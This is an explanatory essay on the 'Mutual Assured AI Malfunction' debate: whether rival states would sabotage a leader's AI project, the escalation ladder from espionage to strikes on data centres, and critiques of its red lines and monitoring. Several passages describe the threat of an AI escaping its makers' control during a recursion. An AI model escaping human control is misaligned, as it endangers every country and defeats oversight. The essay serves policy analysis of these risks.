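# Rival sabotage and deterrence as obstacles to turning an AI lead into dominance

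## How an AI lead could become dominance, and how threats deter

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Some strategists expect that the first state to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could gain dominance, the ability to impose its will on all other states, including nuclear powers. Others doubt that rivals would allow this. A state that saw a competitor nearing dominance would have reason to sabotage the competitor's project first, and a leader that expected sabotage might never make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and much of the later debate concerns their proposal. To follow that debate, readers need to know what an AI project consists of, how a lead in AI might turn into power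 over other states, and how threats deter.

### The parts of an AI project

Developers build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, by running a long calculation on many specialised chips. This calculation, called the training run, adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. These numbers, called the model weights, are the finished product. The parts of such a project that an attacker can destroy are mostly different from the parts a thief can copy.

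Chips and the data centres that house them are the physical part. Leading AI companies spend far more on computing power (compute) than on researchers or data, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, and only a few firms can make chips good enough for frontier work. An attacker can destroy chips or idle them by cutting off a data centre's electricity and cooling. Because chips cannot be copied like files, the owner can replace lost ones only as fast as factories make them, and Taiwan is central to that production. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Destroying a given number of chips should therefore delay the victim less each year, provided the factories survive and keep supplying it.

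A training run lasts weeks or months, and developers save the weights at intervals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, observes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers who discover tampering can restart the run or go back to the last sound version, so they lose progress but not the whole project. Tampering they fail to notice could do more harm, because they would keep building on a flawed model.

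Unlike hardware, a model's weights can be copied, so a thief can get the trained model without paying for the training, though running it at scale still takes chips. Destroying one copy achieves little if the owner keeps others. Theft leaves the owner's capabilities intact and narrows a lead by helping the follower catch up, whereas sabotage holds the leader back.

Finally, researchers carry knowledge that no one can delete and that they take with them when they change jobs. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list the ways American work already reaches Chinese models: smuggled chips, espionage, returning staff, training environments bought on the market, help from American models with research, and distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. A follower can thus copy much of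 a leader's progress without stealing its weights. Experienced researchers are slow to replace today, but that will change if AI systems take over their work, because anyone with the weights can run as many artificial researchers as their chips allow.

### From a lead of months to control over rivals

An AI lead that grows into dominance starts as a small advantage, perhaps a few months, of the kind that leading companies regularly hold over one another. This gives the leader little on its own, because few armies or economies can reorganise around a new technology before the follower catches up.

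An intelligence recursion might change this. In a recursion, many AI systems would design their successors fully autonomously, rather than assist human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Ten thousand copies of it would, on paper, equal a million researchers. They do not assume that progress would speed up a million-fold, and there are good reasons not to, since experiments take chips and time no matter how many researchers there are. They calculate that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Analysts disagree about how fast a recursion could run.

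A recursion could greatly increase the leader's advantage in ability even if its lead in time stayed the same. Suppose the follower is three months behind when the leader's recursion begins, and the recursion multiplies the pace of progress by ten. Three months later, the follower reaches the point where the leader's recursion began. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken thirty months at the old pace. If the follower now starts an identical recursion, it remains three months behind, but the gap in ability is ten times as large as before. If the recursion levels off, the follower will reach the same plateau three months after the leader. In this simple picture, the leader has about three months to turn its advantage into something that lasts, or to stop the follower from catching up.

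To make an AI lead last, a state has to turn it into new weapons or economic strength. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in most contests, for example with a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure all at once, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from going further. With a "strategic monopoly", it could overcome that nuclear deterrent too. The technologies they suggest could make this possible include sensors that reveal the position of submarines, systems that locate every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence good enough to stop whatever an enemy had left to fire. On the economic side, AI that can do most work turns chips into labour, so a country with more chips could outproduce one with more people.

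Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, doubts that an AI lead would convert smoothly into dominance. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that neither country would gain dominance automatically by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. The state that had AGI would still need to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which might sometimes be unworkable. Stokes names five mechanisms by which AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects. Several of these could just as easily weaken the state that built AGI first. The same caution partly applies to superintelligence. A superintelligent system might design an anti-submarine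 sensor in an afternoon, but someone would still have to manufacture thousands of them and put them in the sea.

Control over rivals is the last and most demanding step. A nuclear-armed state that can still destroy several of the leader's cities can refuse the leader's orders. Full dominance therefore requires the leader to neutralise nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons, or to convince the rival that it could.

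A rival can act at every stage of this route, but waiting gives it stronger grounds for an attack while lowering the odds that the attack succeeds. While the lead is still a matter of months, the rival can spend more, hire researchers, distil the leader's models, and buy or steal technology. States already do all of this at modest risk. The rival could also attack at this stage, but the danger might never arrive. Once recursive self-improvement is under way, the danger is far more concrete and the project still sits in data centres that a rival can find and reach, but there may be little time to act. Later, the rival could attack the factories and test sites that new weapons require, although by then its opponent would have much better AI for defence and retaliation. At the last stage, the rival has only its nuclear arsenal to fall back on.

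A rival also has reason to fear that the leader will lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this the likely result of a recursion run at full speed, and an AI that escaped its makers would endanger every country. Even if the Chinese government thought the United States couldn't build a superintelligence that served American power, it could still want to stop the attempt.

### How large the American lead is now

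By measurements available in late 2026, Chinese models trail American ones by between three and eight months. The smallest figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, with the best publicly available closed models. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November. Such a lag grows by a day every day until the follower's next release, so the figure depends on the date of measurement.

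Other measurements put the followers further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. For skill at cyberattack and defence, which bears more directly on military power, the list gives six to seven months as of October, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the best open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the cyber gap in the summer at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The largest estimate, about eight months, comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the arithmetic above, an eight-month lag at the start of a tenfold recursion would grow to eighty months'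 worth of progress, nearly seven years, before the follower could begin its own recursion.

Most of these studies compare open models with closed ones, so they measure the gap between the two countries only indirectly. They also leave out unreleased models. Raschka allows that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which could be true in both China and the United States. Private models matter most for dominance, because a recursion would run inside a laboratory long before any customer saw the results.

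The lead might also grow if American companies stopped sharing their best models. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that today's lag reveals little about how China would fare if conditions changed, since part of its progress comes from American models and chips. They are discussing a slowdown by American companies, but the point also applies to secrecy. If a leader kept its best model to itself, followers would lose the outputs they now distil from. China would then depend more on its own compute, and it has far less than the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI computing power Epoch AI has traced since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

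### How threats deter

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an act by making it seem not worth doing. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as in MIRI's example of arming an ally so that it can resist an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation that would leave the aggressor worse off even if the act succeeded, as when states threaten economic sanctions in response to military aggression. Sabotaging a rival's training run is denial, while threatening its ports or power grid unless it abandons the run is punishment.

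Let *p* be the chance that a bid for dominance succeeds, *G* the value of success to the leader (including the relief of not coming second), and *K* the cost of the project. Let *q* be the chance that the rival carries out a threatened punishment, and *C* the harm it would do. A leader that weighs expected gains against expected losses goes ahead if *pG* is greater than *K* + *qC*. Denial works by lowering *p*, and punishment by raising *q* or *C*. All five values are the leader's own estimates, so a bluff deters if the leader believes it, and capable saboteurs don't deter a leader that has not heard of them or doubts that their government would dare to use them.

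How much sabotage lowers *p* depends on the size of the lead. If an attack sets the leader back six months, a rival that trailed by three months moves ahead, but one that trailed by eight is still behind and has to attack again, this time against an opponent that expects it. In either case, the leader may respond by attacking the rival's project, which could change the gap again.

Strategists also distinguish attacks by their timing. A preemptive attack forestalls an imminent blow. The usual example is June 1967, when Israel struck first at Egypt as Egyptian forces massed in the Sinai desert. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor was preventive, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon at the time. Governments and lawyers accept preemption much more readily than prevention. An attack on an AI project would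 almost always be preventive, because the attacker fears an ability the other side does not yet have. Writers on AI often call such attacks preemptive anyway.

Most thinking about AI deterrence is modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD). During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each acquired a secure second strike, meaning enough weapons that would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker in return. The clearest example is missile submarines, which could still fire after an enemy had destroyed every airfield and missile silo on land, because the enemy could not find them at sea. Neither side could gain by striking first, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences, partly to keep things that way. MAD is deterrence by punishment, and it depends on weapons that still work after an attack. A rival threatening to sabotage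 an AI project, however, must act before the project succeeds, because success might give the leader the means to block sabotage, and perhaps to find the submarines too.

Whether rivals would prevent an AI lead from becoming dominance thus depends on three questions. The first is whether a rival would strike a nuclear-armed power over a danger that has not yet arrived. The second is whether the attack would work, given that the project's owners can copy its weights and replace its chips. The third is whether the prospect of an attack would deter the leader without causing a war. The answers may differ, since a rival might attack and fail, or might never have to attack because the leader is sure that it would and holds back.

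## The 2025 proposal of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that a rival would attack a bid for AI dominance, that the attack would work, and that a leader who understood this would not make the bid. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Besides deterrence, their strategy includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces.

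### A ban backed by airstrikes and a new Manhattan Project

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought this far too little. His TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of chips, track every chip sold, and lower the legal limit on training compute over the years. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the participating states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever built it, so he wanted governments to stop treating AI development as a contest between nations.

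In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, proposed nearly the reverse. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a top priority rating for the supplies they would need. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI in the usual sense. The commissioners unanimously approved the annual report containing this proposal, according to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024). By March 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, had called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against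 Manhattan Project-style super intelligent AI race* (2025).

Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a voluntary moratorium and an American monopoly, without citing Yudkowsky's article. They object to a moratorium because militaries want some of the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the pause. Without inspections or a threat of force, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret. They argue that satellites would spot the site of an American Manhattan Project for AI, and that China would not wait passively for the United States to finish. Hendrycks added in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared, and that the United States could no longer count on a large lead.

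Like Yudkowsky, the three think that restraint may need to be backed by force. But they rely on each state acting to protect itself, rather than on a worldwide coalition, and think that fear of those separate acts would restrain everyone.

### Why a bid for dominance would fail

The argument starts from a dilemma, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, which would threaten its rivals' survival, or lose control of it, which would endanger every country. Rivals therefore have reason to fear both outcomes and need not predict which will happen.

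Some outcomes would be harmless. The builder might keep control and use its AI peacefully, or it might struggle to convert the AI into power, as Stokes suspects of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues need only claim that no great power would stake its survival on these outcomes. Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that Russia, for instance, would take no comfort from American promises of peaceful use.

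The two dangers would affect a rival's own plans differently, however. A government that fears only domination has reason to sabotage the leader while continuing its own project. One that fears losing control of superintelligence should also hesitate to build it itself. If domination is the main fear, as seems likely between rival powers, a standoff requires each side to be able to stop the other, because if only one could, sabotage would merely decide who wins.

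Hendrycks and colleagues infer from this danger that states will act before the project is complete, while they still can. Their case rests largely on the assumption that rivals would react as the United States would. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a March 2025 article in Time, Hendrycks and Schmidt ask American readers to suppose that Beijing was about to reach self-improving superintelligence first. They suggest that the United States might then threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and they see no reason to expect more patience from Xi Jinping or from Vladimir Putin, who they note has little chance of getting the technology first. The thought experiment is plausible, but it provides no evidence about what Chinese or Russian leaders believe. It also largely leaves out the risks to the attacker, which are considerable when the target has nuclear weapons.

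Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that sabotage is easier than protection. An attacker can choose among the chips, power supply, cooling, software and staff, while the owner has to guard them all. They consider burial the obvious defence against missiles, but estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

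If all this is right, a would-be monopolist must expect rivals to stop its project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues think this expectation can restrain states without a treaty, as long as they all recognise their situation.

Sabotage that usually works may not be enough to deter a leader. Let *p*₀ be the chance that a bid for dominance would succeed without interference, and *s* the chance that rivals stop it. The leader's chance of success, *p* in the earlier formula, is then *p*₀(1 − *s*). If rivals impose no further punishment, the leader holds back only if *p*₀(1 − *s*)*G* is less than *K*, where *G* is the value of success and *K* the cost of the project. Suppose a leader values dominance at twenty times the project's cost and thinks it has an even chance of success without interference. Rivals must then stop the project more than nine times in ten to deter it. If the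 leader values dominance more highly, they must stop it even more often.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on a five-rung ladder, with espionage at the bottom. Espionage does no direct harm to a project, but the other four responses depend on it because a government can't choose a target without knowing which project is dangerous. States already spy on one another's technology companies, and Hendrycks told Frazier that the United States was "basically an open book" to China on AI.

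The second rung is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders spoil a model's training or the manufacture of chips. The three authors compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Training runs can go badly without sabotage, so the developers may blame bad luck. Secrecy lowers the risk of retaliation but weakens the deterrent, because a leader that blames its own engineers does not learn that its rivals are determined to stop it, and may try again.

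Overt cyberattacks, which come third, would visibly disrupt a data centre, for example through its power or cooling. The victim would know it had been attacked, so the attack would also serve as a warning. Disrupting a power plant could harm bystanders if the plant also served a city.

The fourth rung is physical strikes on data centres, the measure Yudkowsky had named. Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes are probably unnecessary, but they expect that some leaders would consider them if milder measures failed, because those leaders would think it worse to let one state dominate or destroy the world.

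The top rung is wider hostilities. A state might threaten assets unrelated to AI, or climb the existing steps from a conventional crisis towards nuclear war. At this point deterrence by denial gives way to deterrence by punishment. In the formula, the leader must now add *qC*, the chance of punishment times the harm it would do, to the cost of the project. The leader might therefore hold back even if it expected sabotage to fail often, but only if it believed its rival would risk war.

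### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction. The American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years, and the United States and the Soviet Union eventually settled into mutual deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to follow a similar course. They consider an American or Chinese bid for dominance unstable because it would end in attacks that wrecked both countries' AI infrastructure. They also consider a mutual moratorium unstable, since either side could break it. In the arrangement they consider stable, each side could disable the other's AI projects but has no reason to.

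Hendrycks and colleagues take their main lesson from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A state that could shoot down most of an enemy's retaliation might be tempted to strike first, so each superpower agreed to limit its missile defences and stay exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to fortified data centres. A fortified data centre threatens nobody by itself, but a rival may take it as a sign that the owner is preparing a bid for dominance and wants to be safe from interference. The precedent is mixed, because the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 to build defences against missiles from smaller states. The agreement between the two powers thus ended partly because of third parties, which could happen with AI as well.

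Hendrycks qualified the comparison, telling Frazier that the acronym was largely an allusion and that there were many differences. Another parallel in the interview was with power grids. China and the United States could probably disable parts of each other's grids, but both refrain because the victim would respond in kind and their economies depend on each other.

The AI standoff would exist alongside nuclear deterrence and help preserve it by delaying technologies that could defeat it.

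### What states would have to do to keep the standoff stable

Left alone, a standoff based on sabotage could easily turn into a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several kinds of upkeep:

- Governments should make the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on an AI project for the opening of a general war. Each side should know that the other is ready to attack such projects.
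- They should improve their means of disabling AI projects by cyberattack, so that they have less need of missiles.
- Developers should build large data centres far from cities.
- States should not harden these data centres against each other, and should preferably reach a formal understanding to that effect.
- States should distinguish projects that threaten the balance of power from ordinary AI services, and spare the latter.
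- They should allow inspections. In time, AI systems might carry these out, examining a facility's work on site and reporting only whether it complies.
- They should keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, because deterrence works only on actors who weigh the consequences.

Remote siting follows the Cold War idea of city avoidance, under which strategists preferred to aim nuclear weapons at military bases rather than cities. A remote data centre would also need its own power supply, because if it shared a power plant with a distant city, an attack on the plant would still cut off the city's electricity. Hendrycks acknowledged in the interview with Frazier that an attack on a plant that also served cities would be more provocative.

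Despite advising against hardening, Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect themselves against terrorists and criminals first, and treat protection against superpowers as far harder and less urgent. Hendrycks told Frazier that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take many years and make American companies less competitive, partly because so many of their leading researchers are Chinese nationals. He also thought it would make the standoff less stable. In practice, the two kinds of protection are hard to separate. Vetting staff and isolating networks hinder foreign intelligence services as well as criminal gangs, so a company that relaxed these precautions to reassure Beijing would become more vulnerable to both.

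Separating dangerous projects from ordinary services is difficult too, because a company can use the same chips to train a model one month and to serve customers the next. An attacker watching from outside would see the same building and much the same electricity use. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rely on inspection to make the distinction. They compare mutual observation to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. They worry most about an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers, so inspectors would mainly need to learn whether this was happening.

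These measures would burden the leader more than its rivals. It would have to keep its best projects exposed, while a country far behind would give up little by doing the same. The leader would have little reason to accept this unless it feared losing control of its own AI, doubted that its lead would last, or wanted to be able to stop a rival that overtook it.

### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to postpone superintelligence, but they do not propose a permanent ban. They hope states will meanwhile grow richer from the AI they already have. In the interview with Frazier, Hendrycks suggested that countries could keep competing over chips, robots and drones. Prosperity and trade would give governments more to lose from a conflict, and relations between them might improve.

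"Superintelligence Strategy" suggests that in those calmer conditions, states could attempt an intelligence recursion together. They would proceed slowly under multinational supervision, tolerate little risk, and agree on how to share the benefits. This would address both sides of the dilemma, because joint supervision would keep any one state from using the result to dominate the others, and a slower pace would make a loss of control less likely.

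The plan thus depends on the standoff lasting until rivals trust each other enough to build such a powerful technology together. It sets no date for this. Hendrycks and Khoja describe delaying a destabilising project for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify more reliably. During that time, each side would have to remain able to stop the other, even as both acquired better AI for attack and defence.

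### A description of the world and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the standoff already exists and recommend that states maintain it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats these as separate conclusions. Either could be true without the other. For example, the standoff might already exist but end in war, or it might not exist yet but be worth creating.

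Hendrycks and his co-authors were not consistent about whether Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already existed. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers. In Time that same month, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that "we may soon enter" such a dynamic. Two weeks later, Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing "where the world might be at later", and did not claim that China was talking about this sort of thing.

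These statements can be partly reconciled. Rivals may already be able to sabotage an AI project, and may be willing to do so if one frightened them enough. But deterrence also requires the leader to expect sabotage, and the description was weak on this point. Four months earlier, an official American commission had unanimously endorsed a report calling for a race to AGI. Its members would hardly have done so if they had thought it obvious that China would sabotage the project.

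Delaney turns the description into a forecast in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur. For it to come true, China must expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power, China must attack or threaten to attack, and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts the odds of these steps at about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, which gives a roughly one in four chance that such pressure will delay American AI by at least six months. The figures are personal judgements, but they show how much the overall probability falls when every step has to hold.

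The recommendation can hold even if parts of this are not true today, because governments could make some of them true. But it also depends on a judgement about what is best.

| Premise | If the standoff already exists | If states should maintain it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence endangers other states, whether or not its builder keeps control | Rival governments must believe this | It must be likely enough to justify the risks of a standoff |
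| Rivals would attack before the project succeeds | They must be willing and able to attack now | They could become willing and able |
| Sabotage is easier than protection | It must be true of today's projects | It must stay true, with the help of agreements not to harden, until the standoff ends |
| The leader expects to fail, and holds back | It must expect this now | Warnings and talks could persuade it |
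| A standoff is safer than the alternatives | Not needed | Needed |

If protecting a data centre from a great power is practically impossible, as the proposal claims, states hardly need the agreement it recommends against trying. If they do need one, protection must be possible to some degree, and the standoff is less secure than the proposal suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that even a rumour of fortification could cause alarm. That is a good reason for an agreement, but it also means the standoff could break down over a project that was never safe from attack.

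The authors write that they are not advocating attacks on data centres, but they ask governments to prepare for such attacks and to let rivals know about the preparations. In Time, Hendrycks and Schmidt say that the United States must make clear that any destabilising AI project by a rival "will provoke retaliation". The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm also urged policymakers to implement the strategy. These positions are consistent, since a government can threaten an attack in the hope of never carrying it out. But if the threat fails, the government must either attack or back down, and backing down would weaken its later threats.

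Whether the standoff is safer than the alternatives therefore depends on how often it would fail and what would happen when it did. A race without sabotage might also lead to war or a loss of control. People who agree on the facts about sabotage could still disagree about whether governments should threaten it. Delaney points out that their preferences will depend on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe if they have more time, and how much they would prefer American dominance to a future shared with China.

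## Whether the proposal meets the conditions of deterrence theory

How often a standoff would fail depends first on whether its threats deter anyone. In April 2025, a month after the proposal appeared, MIRI tested it against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing on works such as *Understanding Deterrence* by Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation. Deterrence requires that:

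1. The opponent cannot take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor that line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The opponent believes that it is able to carry out the threat.
5. The opponent believes that it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the opponent hopes to gain.
7. The opponent takes costs and benefits sufficiently into account.

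MIRI's example is the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Everyone would notice an invasion. The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond, a policy called strategic ambiguity, but Beijing knows that invading might bring in American forces and cause severe economic harm. The doubts are about whether the United States would fight, and whether that prospect outweighs what China would gain by taking the island.

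MIRI found the red line to be the main weakness of MAIM. It also doubted that sabotage could do more than delay a project, or that a delay would discourage a state that thought its survival was at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, answered this critique and several others in September 2025. They argue that MAIM meets some of the conditions and does not need to meet others in full.

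### A line that a leader can approach in small steps

Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects such an intelligence recursion to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could draw a line. AI systems that write software on their own are an acceptable product, and similar systems could do AI research. A leader might switch from one use to the other without building anything new, and if the recursion then ran fast, rivals would have little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence. MAIM depends on recursion running at a speed in this middle range. Delaney points out that a very fast recursion might take China by surprise, while a slow one might never give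 the United States a decisive advantage.

Even at a middling speed, a leader can move towards the line gradually, which strategists call salami slicing. Suppose AI systems do half of a laboratory's research this year and four-fifths of it next year. Later, the human researchers only choose among plans that the AI systems propose, and eventually they approve each plan with a click. At every stage, a rival must decide whether that step alone is worth a confrontation with a nuclear power. Each step probably isn't, although together they may amount to the recursion the rival feared. Because the red line includes the word "fully", a laboratory can keep a few people in the process and truthfully deny that it has crossed the line. The laboratory might even gain a dangerous lead without crossing it, so MAIM's main red line doesn't strictly meet the first condition.

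AI researchers see the same difficulty. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits. They disagreed about whether red lines for automated research were a good idea, and even the supporters saw problems. One interviewee said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger. For example, a score on a particular test is easy to define, but it may have little to do with whether AI is about to improve itself. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger but much harder to measure. Another interviewee thought a line set too early would hold back useful work and one set too late would be useless.

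MIRI considers drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make automated researchers possible rather than at their use. This would give rivals more warning, but it would also catch many ordinary projects, because a model that programs better is usually better at AI research too. A foreign government would have to judge these abilities from a distance, when even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task and keep finding ways to improve a model's performance after its main training is over.

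### Whether rivals can watch the line

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections would make up for the limits of spying, and that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspectors. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but gets them only if the threat already works. To avoid this problem, the state would have to threaten targets it can already see, such as AI projects that pose no danger or assets unrelated to AI. Governments have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

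This circularity is only partial, because spies already supply some information, and Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies need little excuse to look for more. A state could also choose a trigger that is easy to see. A defender of MAIM, commenting on another critique, suggests threatening any project that tries to build a large underground data centre. Satellites can spot a big excavation, and recognising one requires no understanding of the software. But the threat would then apply to the building whatever its owner planned to do inside, and a laboratory could run a recursion in an ordinary data centre without triggering it.

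How much rivals can see is more a question of evidence than of deterrence theory. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Many of the 25 researchers also expected companies to keep to themselves any models that greatly speed up AI research, so outsiders couldn't judge the danger from public products.

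### The defence of deliberate ambiguity

Hendrycks and Khoja dispute that deterrence needs precise lines. They argue that a state deters by shaping its opponent's sense of risk, which it can do through precise lines but also through vagueness and continuing talks. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Laws that require "reasonable" conduct likewise restrain people without defining it. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what a jet or drone would have to do to get shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it were sure that nobody would shoot.

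A vague threat is a real answer to salami slicing because it attaches some danger to every further step, whereas a sharp line lets the leader go right up to it. The examples are easier cases than AI, however. A blackout is obvious within minutes, and a foreign government gains little by causing one in peacetime. A laboratory that automates more of its research gains something at every step, and outsiders may not notice. Courts can also settle disagreements between people about what was reasonable, but no such court exists for two great powers that disagree about an AI project.

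Vagueness also makes it easier for a rival to attack by mistake. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the original proposal, expect each side to study the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because neither side could tell when the critical moment had come. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a line can be too vague. They think a rival would learn nothing useful from a threat of sabotage over "AGI", for example, and want governments to keep discussing which developments would provoke them. If that failed, they argue, the first mild attacks would show a state that it had gone too far.

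Governments could do much to meet the third condition simply by telling one another which projects alarm them, but that would not help them monitor those projects.

### Preemption instead of retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which they think works because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible in time to respond and easy to trace. The victim's own weapons would survive and almost certainly reach their targets. Nuclear weapons also stay under their owner's control, and both sides understand the situation. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks the clear trigger, visibility, easy attribution and shared understanding, and they are unsure whether it meets the other conditions.

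Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this criticism judges MAIM by the standards of a different kind of deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, whereas under MAIM a rival disables a project that it sees as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. MAIM therefore doesn't require weapons that can survive a first strike. It also doesn't depend on identifying the saboteur, since a leader that expects sabotage may hold back anyway. The comment in defence of MAIM adds that Wildeford and Delaney discuss attacks by AI systems, whereas MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects.

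The reply is right on the narrow point that deterrence by denial does not need a secure second strike, but the victim may still retaliate against the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider this before it attacked an American AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to argue that ambiguity deters. If it does, it may also deter the saboteurs on whom MAIM relies. The threat would deter mild sabotage least, because nobody expects a nuclear war over one spoiled training run, and would have the most effect on the attacks most likely to stop a large project.

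Attribution also matters when attacks are meant to send a message. The victim must at least recognise the failure as sabotage and connect it with a particular activity, even if the saboteur doesn't identify itself. Hendrycks and Khoja don't need attribution for their point about the general risk of sabotage, but they need some of it when they count on early attacks to clarify a vague red line.

A rival would also have to attack before the leader reached superintelligence, since the leader might then be able to block the attack. A rival that waited for better evidence could lose its chance, so it would be under pressure to act on poor evidence. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of Cold War deterrence by making the threat of a first strike permanent.

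### Whether a lead would be worth an attack

A rival is more willing to take such risks if it expects the leader to gain decisive power. Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons why the leader may not gain such power. Progress may stay smooth, as it did from 2022 to 2025, when China was only about six months behind. China could probably steal the most advanced models. Nuclear powers could harden their arsenals enough to keep the ability to launch a second strike, even against an opponent with superintelligence.

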